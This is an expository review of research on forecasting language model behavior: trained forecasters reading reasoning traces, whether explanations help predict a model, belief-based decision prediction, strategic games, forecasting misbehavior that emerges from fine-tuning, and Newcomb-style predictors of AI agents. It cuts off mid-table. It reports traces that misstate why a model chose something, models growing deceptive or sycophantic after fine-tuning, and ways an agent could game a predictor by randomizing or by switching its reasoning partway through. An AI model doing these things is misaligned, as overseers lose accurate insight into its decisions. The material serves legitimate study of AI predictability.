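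A trace isn't a reliable record of how a model reached its answer. In one of Karvonen and colleagues' examples, a small Qwen3 model had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. In its trace, the model said it chose *Phineas and Ferb* because the show is popular. But it picked that show in all 30 runs when the show was listed first, and in only four of 30 when it was listed last. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (Levy, Goldberg and Stickland, 2026) therefore trains a model to forecast behavior from traces without assuming that their plain meaning is accurate.

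### Labels from ten runs

Their *behavior forecaster* reads one run of the target model, consisting of the prompt, the trace and the answer. One version forecasts how likely another run is to repeat the answer. To get labels for training, Levy and colleagues run the target ten times on each prompt. If *n* runs produce a readable answer and *c* of them, including the run in question, give the same answer as that run, its label is

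(c − 1)/(n − 1).

Suppose the shop's agent grants a claim in seven of ten runs and refuses it in three. Each run that grants the claim gets a label of 6/9, or 0.67, because six of the other nine runs agree with it. Each refusal gets 2/9, or 0.22. The labels average 0.53, which estimates the agreement rate, but the separate labels also show which answer is the agent's usual one.

Another version forecasts how much the answer depends on each part of the prompt. The researchers delete one part at a time, such as a single piece of evidence, and run the target ten times on each shortened prompt. If the original answer appears in a share *a* of runs on the full prompt and a share *b* after the deletion, the label is

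(a − b)/a,

with negative values set to zero. Suppose the agent grants a claim in nine of ten runs, but in only three of ten without the sentence that mentions a photo. That sentence's label is (0.9 − 0.3)/0.9, or 0.67. Levy and colleagues keep only prompts where one answer appears in at least 70 percent of the original runs, so that ordinary variation doesn't look like an effect of the deletion. The method needs no human labeling, but a prompt with 20 removable sentences requires 210 runs.

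The prompts came from three datasets. In FEVEROUS, the model judges whether evidence from Wikipedia supports a claim. In RuleTaker, it judges whether a statement follows from a list of facts and rules. TreeCut contains mathematical word problems. The main target was OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model. Its developers have published its training data, so the researchers could check that it hadn't seen the test questions. They also used Qwen3.5-2B, but not on TreeCut, because its traces there were too long for the available computing power.

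### A copy of the target model

Levy and colleagues build the forecaster by copying the target and adding a small network that turns the copy's activations into a forecast. They then train the copy and the added network together. They start from the target's weights because these already produce internal representations suited to the target's reasoning text.

For deletions, they also repeat the prompt after the answer. A language model processes text from left to right, so a prompt sentence's activations can reflect the trace and the answer only in the repeated copy.

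### Comparison with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6

Levy and colleagues gave the same prompts, traces and answers to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 and asked them for the same forecasts. Neither had any training on the target's behavior. The scores are rank correlations, which are 1 if the forecasts put the cases in the same order as the labels and 0 if the two orders are unrelated:

| Target and forecast | Trained forecaster | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
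|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo: repeating the answer | 0.571 | 0.305 | 0.308 |
| OLMo: effect of deletions | 0.731 | 0.672 | 0.690 |
| Qwen: repeating the answer | 0.740 | 0.224 | 0.267 |
| Qwen: effect of deletions | 0.653 | 0.417 | 0.522 |

The forecaster used less than a ten-thousandth of the computation estimated for the readers, because it makes each forecast in a single pass instead of writing out its own reasoning. That figure excludes the many runs of the target model needed to produce the training labels.

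For OLMo, the forecaster's lead on deletions was small. Its lead on repeated answers was much larger but varied between datasets:

| OLMo: repeating the answer | Trained forecaster | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVEROUS | 0.580 | 0.537 | 0.607 |
| RuleTaker | 0.627 | 0.245 | 0.069 |
| TreeCut | 0.140 | 0.058 | −0.043 |

Opus did slightly better than the forecaster on FEVEROUS, and none of the three did well on TreeCut. The forecaster had a clear advantage only on RuleTaker, and the rank correlation there may understate how well Opus did. The ordinary correlation, which also reflects the size of the differences, was 0.692 for Opus and 0.887 for the forecaster. Perhaps OLMo repeats most of its RuleTaker answers almost every time, and Opus identified the exceptions but ranked the rest nearly at random.

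Neither kind of correlation measures calibration, so a shop that wanted to act on a 90 percent forecast would have to check separately that such forecasts come true about 90 percent of the time.

### What the trace adds

The researchers also trained versions of the OLMo forecaster with less information:

| Information | Repeating the answer | Effect of deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.348 | 0.567 |
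| Prompt and answer | 0.316 | 0.714 |
| Prompt, trace and answer | 0.568 | 0.723 |

The paper concludes that removing the trace substantially hurts both kinds of forecast, but its results support this only for repeated answers. For deletions, the correlation fell by only 0.009, which could be chance because each version had only one training run. Most of what the forecaster learned about deletions must have come from the prompt and the answer, perhaps because they often show which facts the answer depends on.

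For repeated answers, the prompt alone gave a correlation of 0.348, so part of the full score comes from recognizing prompts on which OLMo's answers vary. The trace clearly raises the score, but these pooled scores can't show how well the forecaster separates usual from unusual answers to the same prompt.

Starting from random weights lowered the correlation to 0.477 for repeated answers and 0.534 for deletions. This shows that pretraining helps, but it doesn't show that the predictor has to start from the target's own weights, because a random start also removes everything the model had learned about language. Starting from a different pretrained model would be a fairer test. In Karvonen and colleagues' experiments on prompt edits, another model trained on the same data predicted the target as well as the target predicted itself.

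Training only the added network and leaving the copy of OLMo unchanged gave 0.475 and 0.245. The target's activations therefore contain some of the needed information, but the forecaster works much better when training also changes the copy.

### New kinds of problem

The forecaster transferred fairly well to a related set of questions. After training on the other parts of FEVEROUS, it scored 0.565 for deletions and 0.311 for repeated answers on the numerical part, compared with 0.463 and 0.223 for the better of the two untrained readers.

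Entirely new datasets were harder. Levy and colleagues trained forecasters on two datasets and tested them on the third, before and after up to about 600 steps of further training on it:

| New dataset | Deletions: before | After | Repeated answers: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVEROUS | 0.368 | 0.641 | 0.242 | 0.539 |
| RuleTaker | 0.446 | 0.661 | 0.005 | 0.438 |
| TreeCut | 0.650 | 0.846 | 0.118 | 0.193 |

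Before the further training, GPT-5.4 and Opus did better on deletions in all three datasets. Someone who wants to predict behavior on an unfamiliar kind of request, and has no labeled runs, might therefore do better to ask a strong general-purpose model.

When adapted to predict whether OLMo would have answered differently without a hint in the prompt, the deletion forecaster scored 0.800, compared with 0.768 for Opus. A forecaster trained only on hints scored 0.732, so training on deletions first helped.

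### How much an explanation helps

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tests whether a model's explanation of one answer helps predict the model's answer to a similar question. For example, the target model reads a patient's profile, decides whether the patient has heart disease, and explains why. A predictor sees this profile, the target's answer, and a second profile that differs in at most two features, such as age. The predictor forecasts the target's answer for the second patient, once without the explanation and once with it.

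The paper's measure, *normalized simulatability gain*, is

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

The gain from explanations can be measured as the increase in forecasting accuracy divided by the largest possible increase. This ratio is 1 if explanations make every forecast correct, 0 if they don't change accuracy, and negative if they make forecasts worse. For GPT-5.2, explanations raised the average accuracy of five predictor models from 72.50 to 82.05 percent. That is an increase of 9.55 points out of a possible 27.50, or 34.7 percent, so explanations reduced the number of errors by about a third.

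The study used 7,000 pairs of questions and 18 target models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The gains in forecasting from explanations ranged from 11.0 to 36.5 percent. They also varied by subject, from 43 percent for predicting diabetes to 6 percent for moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. On the dilemmas, explanations from one Gemma 3 model made forecasts worse, with a gain of −30 percent.

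Part of the gain comes from correcting a bias in the predictors. When the target's answer stayed the same, predictors without the explanation wrongly forecast a change 17 to 39 percent of the time, depending on the predictor. With it, they did so 12 to 20 percent of the time. A predictor that always forecast "same answer" would never make this mistake, so the raw gain may not all reflect information about how the target decides.

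To test whether the explanation has to come from the target model, the researchers replaced it with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. The gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, for example from 35.9 to 31.7 percent for the GPT-5 models. This drop supports the case for privileged access, but about nine tenths of the gain remained. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from reasons that another capable model would also give for the same answer.

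The paper counts an explanation as "highly misleading" if all five predictors are wrong after reading it, which happened in 5.8 percent of cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 15.1 percent for the smallest Qwen3 model. Some of these errors would probably have happened anyway, because the count doesn't require that any predictor was right before reading the explanation. In one misleading case, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

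### Whether the two results conflict

Levy and colleagues argue that reading traces at face value is unreliable, while *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* concludes that explanations help an outside reader. Levy and colleagues compare readers with a forecaster trained on the target's behavior, whereas the other study compares readers with and without an explanation. Both conclusions can be true, because a trace or explanation can improve a reader's forecasts even if they remain less accurate than a trained forecaster's. GPT-5.4 and Opus were good at predicting the effect of deletions for OLMo, but Levy and colleagues' comparison has no scores for them without the trace, so we can't tell from it how much the trace helped.

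An explanation gives reasons, which help predict what the model will answer when the facts change. Predicting whether a rerun will repeat the answer instead requires knowing how close the decision was. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* notes that a perfectly faithful explanation would report the model's uncertainty, but that explanations don't do this in practice.

Traces also differ from explanations written for a reader. For the Qwen3 models, explanations produced larger gains than traces, which were about five times as long. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found the opposite with three small open models answering questions about Wikipedia passages. Reasoning written before the answer raised a predictor's accuracy by 18 to 24 percentage points, while explanations written afterward raised it by only 3 to 4. The follow-up questions were about the same passage,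 so the reasoning could help just by containing relevant facts. In one example, the reasoning already included the fact that the passage did not mention the office in the follow-up question.

Karvonen and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with the evidence that explanations help prediction. They tested whether a model's explanation of its unexpected behavior helped five other models predict the effect of prompt edits. Predictions were no better with ordinary explanations than with the transcript alone. Training the target model to explain itself helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong. The researchers suggest that differences between the tasks explain the conflicting results. A patient's profile has about a dozen features, and an explanation can name the ones that matter. It is much harder to guess that a show's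 position in a list caused a model to choose it.

How much an explanation helps also depends on the predictor's ability. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, explanations raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points for the two strongest predictors and by 11 to 12 points for the others. Explanations are therefore most likely to help a weak predictor on a task with a few visible considerations.

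People may also overestimate how much they have learned from an explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance, but their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

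## Predicting choices and conduct instead of correctness

Someone who can solve a mathematics problem can predict that a capable model will reach the same solution, without knowing anything else about the model. This doesn't work for choices without a right answer, such as whether the shop's agent accepts a supplier's offer of kettles at $21 each or makes a counter-offer. A predictor of those choices can only learn from what the agent has done before.

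The agent's decision can also depend on things that wouldn't change the answer to an arithmetic question. It might pay $21 for one kettle but not for a thousand, or accept a price described as a discount and reject the same price described as a cost. It might also hold out longer if it expects the supplier to lower the price. A predictor with a long record of the agent's past purchases could still get the next one wrong if it overlooks any of these factors.

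### Predicting decisions from a hidden belief

One approach is to infer what a model believes about a case and predict its decisions from those beliefs. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) treats a belief as a hidden number *z* between 0 and 1, the model's degree of confidence that a statement is true. The paper estimates *z* from some of the model's answers and tests whether *z* predicts the others.

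The study used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the statement was that a patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it was that a certain player is a werewolf in Werewolf, a party game in which players try to identify hidden enemies. In the third, it was that one version of a social science experiment produces a higher average result than another.

Nine models answered 16 prompts about each case, at temperature 1. Three prompts asked how likely the statement was, and 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of the 13 left the model to decide on its own terms. The other twelve specified a probability threshold, the relative costs of the two possible mistakes, or the payoffs of a bet. For example, these three instructions all imply saying yes when the probability is at least 20 percent:

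- Screen the patient if the chance of disease is at least 20 percent.
- Treat a missed case as four times as costly as an unnecessary screening.
- Consider a bet that wins 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise.

If τ is the threshold, one version of the prediction formula is

logit P(yes) = α + β[logit(z) − logit(τ)],

where logit(x) is ln(x/(1 − x)), and α and β come from the model's answers in other cases. Suppose α is 0 and the model's belief that a patient has the disease is 30 percent. If β is 3, the model will say yes 83 percent of the time at a threshold of 20 percent, and 39 percent of the time at a threshold of one third. If β is 1, the figures are 63 and 46 percent, so the belief is much weaker evidence about the decision.

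In the main test, Smolin and Wilder fitted a separate curve for each prompt. For new cases, they estimated *z* from the three likelihood answers and predicted the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. For highly capable models, the concordance index (AUROC extended to outcomes with more than two values) was between 0.8 and 0.95, and R² was between 60 and 90 percent. For yes-or-no decisions, this R² equals Brier skill with each prompt's own average as the reference forecast, so learning only that a model accepts most bets with generous odds does not raise a predictor's score.

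Less capable models scored much lower. Their decisions still tended to follow the estimated belief, but only weakly and with a lot of noise.

In a harder test, the researchers predicted decisions for kinds of prompt or domain that were missing from the training data. They fitted the formula to two of the three ways of stating the threshold and predicted decisions under the third. They also fitted it to two domains and predicted the third, and then combined both changes. AUROC stayed close to 1 and R² was roughly 0.6 to 0.8 for the best models, but accuracy fell significantly for weaker ones.

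### What capability makes easier to predict

These results suggest that more capable models are easier to predict in one respect, because their decisions follow more closely from their beliefs and instructions. Weaker models often needed a stronger belief to accept a bet than to say yes under an equivalent threshold. This difference was largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models Smolin and Wilder examined for it. For the best models, one stated probability gave over 90 percent of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. A predictor could then ask for only that probability and compare it with the threshold.

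That still requires asking the target model about the same case. A predictor who can't ask has to forecast the model's belief, and a capable model's belief about an unfamiliar patient may be no easier to guess than a weak model's.

The belief can also change from run to run. In a separate test, the researchers had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case several times, then sampled several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences in the reasoning. Predictions were generally better when they used answers given after the same reasoning as the decision. Questioning one copy of a model therefore gives somewhat weaker evidence about another copy than about the one questioned.

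The study also leaves out much of what makes choices hard to predict. Twelve of the 13 decisions came with instructions on how to weigh the possible outcomes, so the model's own preferences could have little effect. Every decision was a single step that depended on one yes-or-no fact. Even in Werewolf, the models judged a recorded game instead of playing against opponents who could respond.

A model's reported preferences can be a poor guide to its choices in a game. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted a predictor to models' answers about their preferences, then used it to forecast their choices in the last round of several games. In every game, every model earned more than predicted. The gap was especially large for the Muse and Qwen models in a public goods game, where players decide how much to contribute to a shared pool.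 Their answers implied a fairly even division, but their choices left their partners with much less.

### Cooperation with a correlated stranger

Games also add uncertainty about the other player. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. In one version, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Defecting scores more whatever the other player does. But a player who expects the other to make the same choice may prefer to cooperate, because two cooperators do better than two defectors.

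*Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Za, Panos and Čuhel, ICML 2026 workshop) analyzed more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models in strategic games. When models appear to favor copies of themselves, the study attributes this to an expectation that the two players' choices are correlated. Models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a correlated copy. Knowing whether a model expects the other player to reason as it does is therefore more useful for predicting cooperation than knowing whether the two are the same model.

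The same instruction about "rationality" shifted the behavior of some model families in opposite directions, so a predictor trained on one family could get the direction of the effect wrong for another. Models also varied markedly in how forgiving or exploitative they were in repeated games.

Za and colleagues then predicted each model's behavior in new scenarios from its behavior in only five to ten others. The average R² was 0.51, and the highest was 0.70. That is a good result from so few observations, but any single choice still depends on the random draw, so an R² of 0.51 doesn't mean that half the choices are predictable.

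*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) found that a single line in the prompt could sharply change a model's choice. The line told each of nine models how similar the other player's decision-making was to its own, on a scale from 0 to 100 percent. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time, so always predicting defection would have been almost perfect. With a similarity score, six models went from always defecting at 0 percent to always cooperating at 100 percent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70 percent when the similarity score was 80 percent, but it always defected at a score of 100 percent.

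A simple calculation predicts some of these changes. Suppose a model treats the score *b* as the chance that the other player will copy a decision to cooperate, and assumes that player will otherwise defect. Cooperating earns 2b points on average and defecting earns 1, so the model should cooperate when *b* is above 50 percent. Adding 3 points whenever the other player cooperates raises the reward for mutual cooperation to 5, which lowers the threshold to 20 percent. In the experiment, the models switched to cooperating at lower scores when the rewards for cooperation were higher, though in the original game the six models reached full cooperation only at scores between 60 and 80 percent.

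The calculation doesn't cover the effect of wording. Some models cooperated significantly less when the prompt described how different the players were instead of how similar. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 also responded to similarity scores that supposedly came from coin tosses or die rolls, which are no evidence about the other player. Predictions that assume these models ignore irrelevant information would therefore be wrong.

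Because models differ so much, a predictor may need new observations for each release. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) provides 38 games that researchers can rerun on new models to track how behavior changes between releases.

### Learning an unfamiliar agent's habits

The experiment in *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) is closer to the case of the negotiating shop agent. Its predictor forecasts whether an agent will accept an offer, using only the public record of the game and up to 16 earlier games by the same agent. The predictor learned from 13 agents, each running on a different model, and was tested on 91 agents that students had built around Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash models, with varying instructions and control software.

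The predictor gives a small open model the offers and messages so far, then passes its activations to a classifier along with facts such as the current price. In a game about dividing a sum of money, the best AUROC rose from 0.67 with no earlier games to 0.83 with 16. In a game about the price of an item, it rose only from 0.81 to 0.85. Gemini 2.5 Flash, given the 16 games and asked for a forecast, did 6 to 7 points worse in both.

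The 0.81 shows how much a choice can depend on the situation. Almost any buyer will accept a sufficiently low price, so a predictor can rank many decisions correctly without knowing anything about the buyer. The agent's identity mattered more in the money-dividing game. When Shapira and colleagues removed the marker that showed which games came from the same agent, AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.78 in that game but by only 0.01 in the price game.

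### Forecasting misbehavior from training data

Developers may also want to predict a model's conduct before they finish training it. Fine-tuning on examples with a narrow flaw, such as business advice that flatters the customer, can make a model misbehave in unrelated ways. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether predictors could anticipate such misbehavior from the training data. Each forecast covered one target model, one fine-tuning dataset and one of 16 kinds of misbehavior, such as deception or sycophancy.

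To find out what happened, the researchers fine-tuned the models and sampled 20 answers to each of 200 multiple-choice questions for each kind of misbehavior. Each question had exactly one misaligned option. A misbehavior counted as having emerged if the model chose those options significantly more often than before fine-tuning, and by more than harmless fine-tuning would explain. The benchmark covers 17 models and 32 datasets. The test used the five most capable models with datasets that the predictors hadn't trained on. Misbehavior emerged in 95 of the 426 combinations, or 22 percent.

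| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Target model forecasting itself | 0.448 |
| Frontier model asked directly | 0.48–0.65 |
| Open model fine-tuned to make these forecasts | 0.682 |
| Base rate of each kind of misbehavior | 0.713 |
| Frontier model shown weaker models' results | 0.72–0.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol given four signals | 0.785 |
| Logistic regression on the same four signals | 0.801 |

The target models did slightly worse than chance at forecasting themselves. They were weaker than the frontier models in the comparison, so the result may reflect poor forecasting in general. It doesn't contradict the self-prediction advantage in *Looking Inward*, where models predicted their next answers rather than the effects of further training.

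Showing a frontier model how weaker models had changed after training on the same data helped considerably. But someone has to fine-tune those weaker models first. The four-signal system avoids this for a new dataset, though it learned from 2,336 earlier results. Its signals are:

- how often this kind of misbehavior emerged in earlier training runs;
- how coherently the new data pushes a model toward it;
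- how strongly the data pushes toward any kind of misbehavior;
- how often the target chose the misaligned options before fine-tuning.

One language model searches the dataset and writes a report on it, and another uses the report to score the second signal for each kind of misbehavior. The third signal is the highest of those scores.

A constant forecast of the 22 percent base rate would have a Brier score of 0.173. The logistic regression scored 0.134, a skill score of about 0.23. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well from the same signals, but its Brier score was 0.206, worse than the constant forecast.

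The base rates in the table beat every frontier model asked directly, because some kinds of misbehavior emerge much more often than others. But when Chen and colleagues compared datasets for one kind of misbehavior at a time, the base rate's AUROC was exactly 0.5. The four-signal system reached 0.79, so reading the data helps identify which datasets are dangerous.

The system predicts much less about how one model will differ from another, because only the fourth signal depends on the target model and its weight is small. In an otherwise average case, raising that signal by one standard deviation lowers the forecast only from 12 percent to about 10 percent. The researchers therefore describe the system as mostly estimating how hazardous a dataset is.

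Answers to test questions may also be a poor guide to how a model behaves in conversation. Chen and colleagues used the forecasts to remove suspect examples from a real chat dataset. All four models they compared chose fewer misaligned options on test questions after training on the filtered data than after training on the full dataset. They then ran 1,500 simulated conversations of up to 30 turns with each version of GPT-4.1. The version trained on the filtered data did not behave better than the other by more than chance could explain.

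## What a Newcomb-style predictor of an AI agent needs

In Newcomb's problem, unlike in most decisions, what an agent's choice pays depends on a forecast of that choice. In *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, Nozick (1969) imagines a being that has often predicted other people's choices correctly and, as far as the chooser knows, has never been wrong about the chooser's own. The chooser faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1 million or nothing, and takes either the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Before the choice, the being put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing.

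A supplier could set up a smaller version of Newcomb's problem for the shop's purchasing agent. The supplier first fixes a price, taking $100 off if it predicts that the agent won't claim a $10 rebate. The agent then decides whether to claim the rebate before it sees the price.

### Two answers and a threshold

*Evidential* decision theory ranks acts by their expected payoff given that the agent performs them. Let *a* be the probability that the predictor forecast one-boxing if the agent one-boxes, and *b* the probability that it forecast one-boxing if the agent two-boxes. The expected payoffs are

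one-boxing: 1,000,000a,

two-boxing: 1,000 + 1,000,000b,

so one-boxing is better when

a − b > 0.001.

If the predictor is right with the same probability *R* about both kinds of agent, then a = R and b = 1 − R, and the condition becomes R > 50.05 percent. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) gives the example of a predictor that is right 90 percent of the time, for which the expected payoff is $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for both. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two prizes. In the supplier's game that ratio is 10 to 100, so a − b must exceed 0.1, which means R must exceed 55 percent.

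Causal decision theory ranks acts by what they would bring about. The opaque box is already full or empty, so the agent's choice can't change the probability *f* that it is full. One-boxing has an expected payoff of $1,000,000*f* and two-boxing has one of $1,000,000*f* + $1,000, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every value of *f*, however accurate the predictor is. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) describes the difference between the evidential and causal theories in statistical terms. The evidential theorist compares average payoffs among agents who actually choose each act, while the causal theorist compares the average payoffs that would result if an outside intervention set the act.

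Philosophers have argued over these answers since 1969. One-boxers point out that they usually leave with $1 million, and two-boxers reply that every one-boxer could have had $1,000 more. According to Neal, Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60 percent of the time. Neal thinks many people would still take only one.

Predictability matters to a causal decision theorist who can act before the forecast. If an agent commits to one-boxing before the predictor examines it, the commitment helps to cause the forecast. With a predictor that is right 90 percent of the time about both kinds of commitment, committing to one-boxing has an expected payoff of $900,000, which is $799,000 more than the $101,000 expected from committing to two-boxing. A developer is in this position with any model it trains, because the training comes before anyone studies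 the finished model. But training a new model to one-box gains nothing if the predictor forecasts from records of an earlier version, because the training then has no effect on the forecast.

Neal argues that causal decision theorists should also one-box if the predictor works by simulating the chooser's thoughts. A chooser who can't tell whether it is the original or the simulation is equally likely to be either. One-boxing costs the original $1,000 if the chooser is the original and earns the original $1 million if the chooser is the simulation, for an average gain of $499,500. This assumes that a simulated chooser cares what the original receives. A language model in a trial run may be in a similar position, since its prompt can be identical to the real one. Neal cautions, however, that the right choice for an AI may not be the right choice for a human.

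### Why accuracy is the wrong score

Suppose 95 percent of agents one-box. One predictor says "one-box" every time, and another is right about 80 percent of the agents of each kind:

| Predictor | Accuracy | a | b | a − b | One-boxers' average | Two-boxers' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "one-box" | 95% | 1 | 1 | 0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Right about 80% of each kind | 80% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | $800,000 | $201,000 |

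The constant forecast is more accurate, but it fills the box for everybody, so even an evidential theorist should take both boxes.

A small gain in accuracy can also come with a large gain in the difference between *a* and *b*. In one of Neal's examples, 80 percent of people belong to a category in which 5 percent one-box, and the rest belong to a category in which 55 percent do. Forecasting "two-box" for everyone is right 85 percent of the time. Forecasting the more common choice in each category is right 87 percent of the time, but it raises *a* from 0 to 0.73 and *b* only from 0 to 0.11, so the difference rises from 0 to 0.63.

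AUROC is a better guide than accuracy. For yes-or-no forecasts it equals (1 + *a* − *b*)/2, so an AUROC of 0.8 means that *a* − *b* is 0.6 at any base rate. A predictor that produces probabilities also needs a cut-off for filling the box, which determines *a* and *b*. If the forecasts for one-boxers and two-boxers follow two bell curves of equal width, the best cut-off gives a difference of 0.29 at an AUROC of 0.7. Even an AUROC of 0.51 gives 0.014, fourteen times the threshold of 0.001 set by stakes of a thousand dollars against a million, so the evidential argument requires very little predictive skill.

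So little skill is hard to demonstrate. A test could need about two million agents of each kind to separate a difference of 0.001 from zero by two standard errors. A difference of 0.6 would show up clearly with 20 of each, but if 95 percent of agents one-box, finding 20 two-boxers means testing about 400.

The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky came fairly close to measuring the difference in people, in a 1992 experiment that Neal reviews. Their 40 participants answered several dozen questions about Prisoner's Dilemmas and then faced a Newcomb problem with small stakes. The researchers told them that a program had predicted each person's choice from the earlier answers, and that 92 percent of one-boxers had found the prize, against 17 percent of two-boxers, a difference of 0.75. No such program existed. In the experiment, 65 percent of participants took one box. Shafir and Tversky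 later found a simple rule, based on the earlier answers, that would have correctly predicted 70 percent of the one-boxers and 71 percent of the two-boxers. It would have wrongly predicted one-boxing for the other 29 percent of two-boxers, so its difference is 0.41. Always guessing "one-box" would have been 65 percent accurate, with a difference of zero. Neal considers the rule's figures too high, because the researchers chose it using the same 40 people.

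### Different agents and different runs

The same language model agent can choose differently on two runs. Neal describes a population in which half the choosers one-box with probability 0.8 and half with probability 0.2. A predictor that recognizes each chooser's type and forecasts its usual choice will predict one-boxing for 80 percent of one-boxers and 20 percent of two-boxers, a difference of 0.6 across the population.

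For any single chooser it is zero. If an agent one-boxes 80 percent of the time, this predictor fills the box on every run, including the runs in which the agent takes both boxes and leaves with $1,001,000. Anyone who forecasts from the model and the prompt alone also gives every run of a task the same forecast, so their within-task AUROC is 0.5 however well they estimate the agent's probabilities.

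The difference that matters to an evidential agent depends on what the agent knows about itself. Neal requires the predictor's reliability to hold given everything the agent knows, including its own half-formed inclinations. An agent that knows its type, and how the predictor treats that type, can work out the chance that the box is full before choosing. Its choice then gives it no further evidence about the box, so evidential theory also recommends taking both boxes. If the agent doesn't know its type, the difference of 0.6 applies.

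Neal considers an intermediate case, in which a chooser knows which of two categories they belong to but not how people in either category tend to choose. The predictor is right 70 percent of the time overall, and the categories contain 80 and 20 percent of the population. A chooser with no prior view about either category should expect the predictor to be right about them 72 percent of the time if they are in the larger category and 63 percent if they are in the smaller one, both still far above the threshold.

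A predictor could reach a difference of 1 across runs of one agent by replaying the random draw. Neal notes that anyone could copy a digital chooser and its artificial surroundings, run the copy on a faster computer, and get a perfect prediction.

The predictor could instead read the opening of the agent's reasoning and fill the box before the agent finishes. This changes the problem, because the early reasoning now helps cause the prediction. An agent that understood this could argue for taking one box at the start and switch to two at the end. Neal therefore insists that the chooser have ample time to think after the boxes are filled, and rejects as ridiculous a proposal to predict people's choices from brain signals less than half a second before they become aware of choosing.

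### When the payoff depends on probabilities

A predictor might only need to know an agent's *policy*, the probabilities with which it chooses its actions, rather than guess individual runs. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) defines a *Newcomblike decision process*, in which rewards depend on the agent's action and also directly on its policy. In the paper's practical example, drivers who know that a type of self-driving car rarely takes risks may cut it off more often. They are responding to how that car usually drives, without forecasting its next maneuver.

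In their version of Newcomb's problem the prizes are 10 and 5. If the agent one-boxes with probability *x*, the opaque box is full with probability *x*, whichever action the agent then draws. One-boxing pays 10x on average and two-boxing pays 5 + 10x. The policy as a whole earns

x(10x) + (1 − x)(5 + 10x) = 5 + 5x.

Two-boxing earns 5 more reward than one-boxing under every policy, yet the best policy is to one-box every time. With the original prizes, a policy that one-boxes with probability x earns 1,000 + 999,000x dollars on average. Bell and colleagues consider a predictor that knows the policy's probabilities more realistic for AI than one that guesses the action itself, since a program can draw its actions pseudo-randomly while its source code reveals the probabilities. They add that a predictor can always estimate the probabilities by sampling.

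Calibrated probabilities then matter more than correct guesses. Suppose an agent one-boxes in 90 percent of runs. A predictor that always fills the box is right in 90 percent of runs, but it treats the agent as if it never two-boxed. A predictor that fills the box with probability 0.9 matches the agent's choice in only 82 percent of runs, but it treats the agent's policy exactly as specified in the model.

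The probabilities also have to change when the policy does. A predictor that reports the population's base rate for every agent can be calibrated without giving any agent a reason to one-box. Suppose the forecast probability is c + sx, where *s* measures how strongly it follows the policy. The agent's expected payoff is

1,000,000(c + sx) + 1,000(1 − x),

which increases with *x* only if *s* is above 0.001. The threshold is the same as before, but *s* compares policies instead of individual choices. Causal theorists can accept this argument too, provided that whoever picks the policy does so before the forecast.

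The rule for filling the box can reward an agent for randomizing. If the predictor knows the agent's exact probability of one-boxing, *x*, and fills the box whenever *x* is above one half, the agent can one-box 51 percent of the time and average $1,000,490. Nozick prevented this by stipulating that the being leaves the box empty for anyone it expects to randomize. Neal calculates that if a predictor runs three simulations and follows the majority, the best policy is to one-box about 99.98 percent of the time, which earns eight cents more on average than always one-boxing. More simulations would estimate *x* more precisely and bring the possible gain closer to $500. A single trial run avoids the problem, because a predictor that copies its result fills the box with probability *x*.

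Training in such an environment may not lead to the best policy. Bell and colleagues studied *value-based* reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns an average reward for each action and increasingly picks the action with the highest. Two-boxing always appears to earn 5 more than one-boxing. They prove that if such an agent keeps trying both actions and settles on a policy, that policy must be two-boxing, which earns it 5 instead of 10. The proof doesn't cover methods that adjust the policy directly, which developers more often use for language models.

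### Which measurements help

Few of the standard measurements of predictability give *a* and *b* directly:

| Measurement | Use to a Newcomb-style predictor | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
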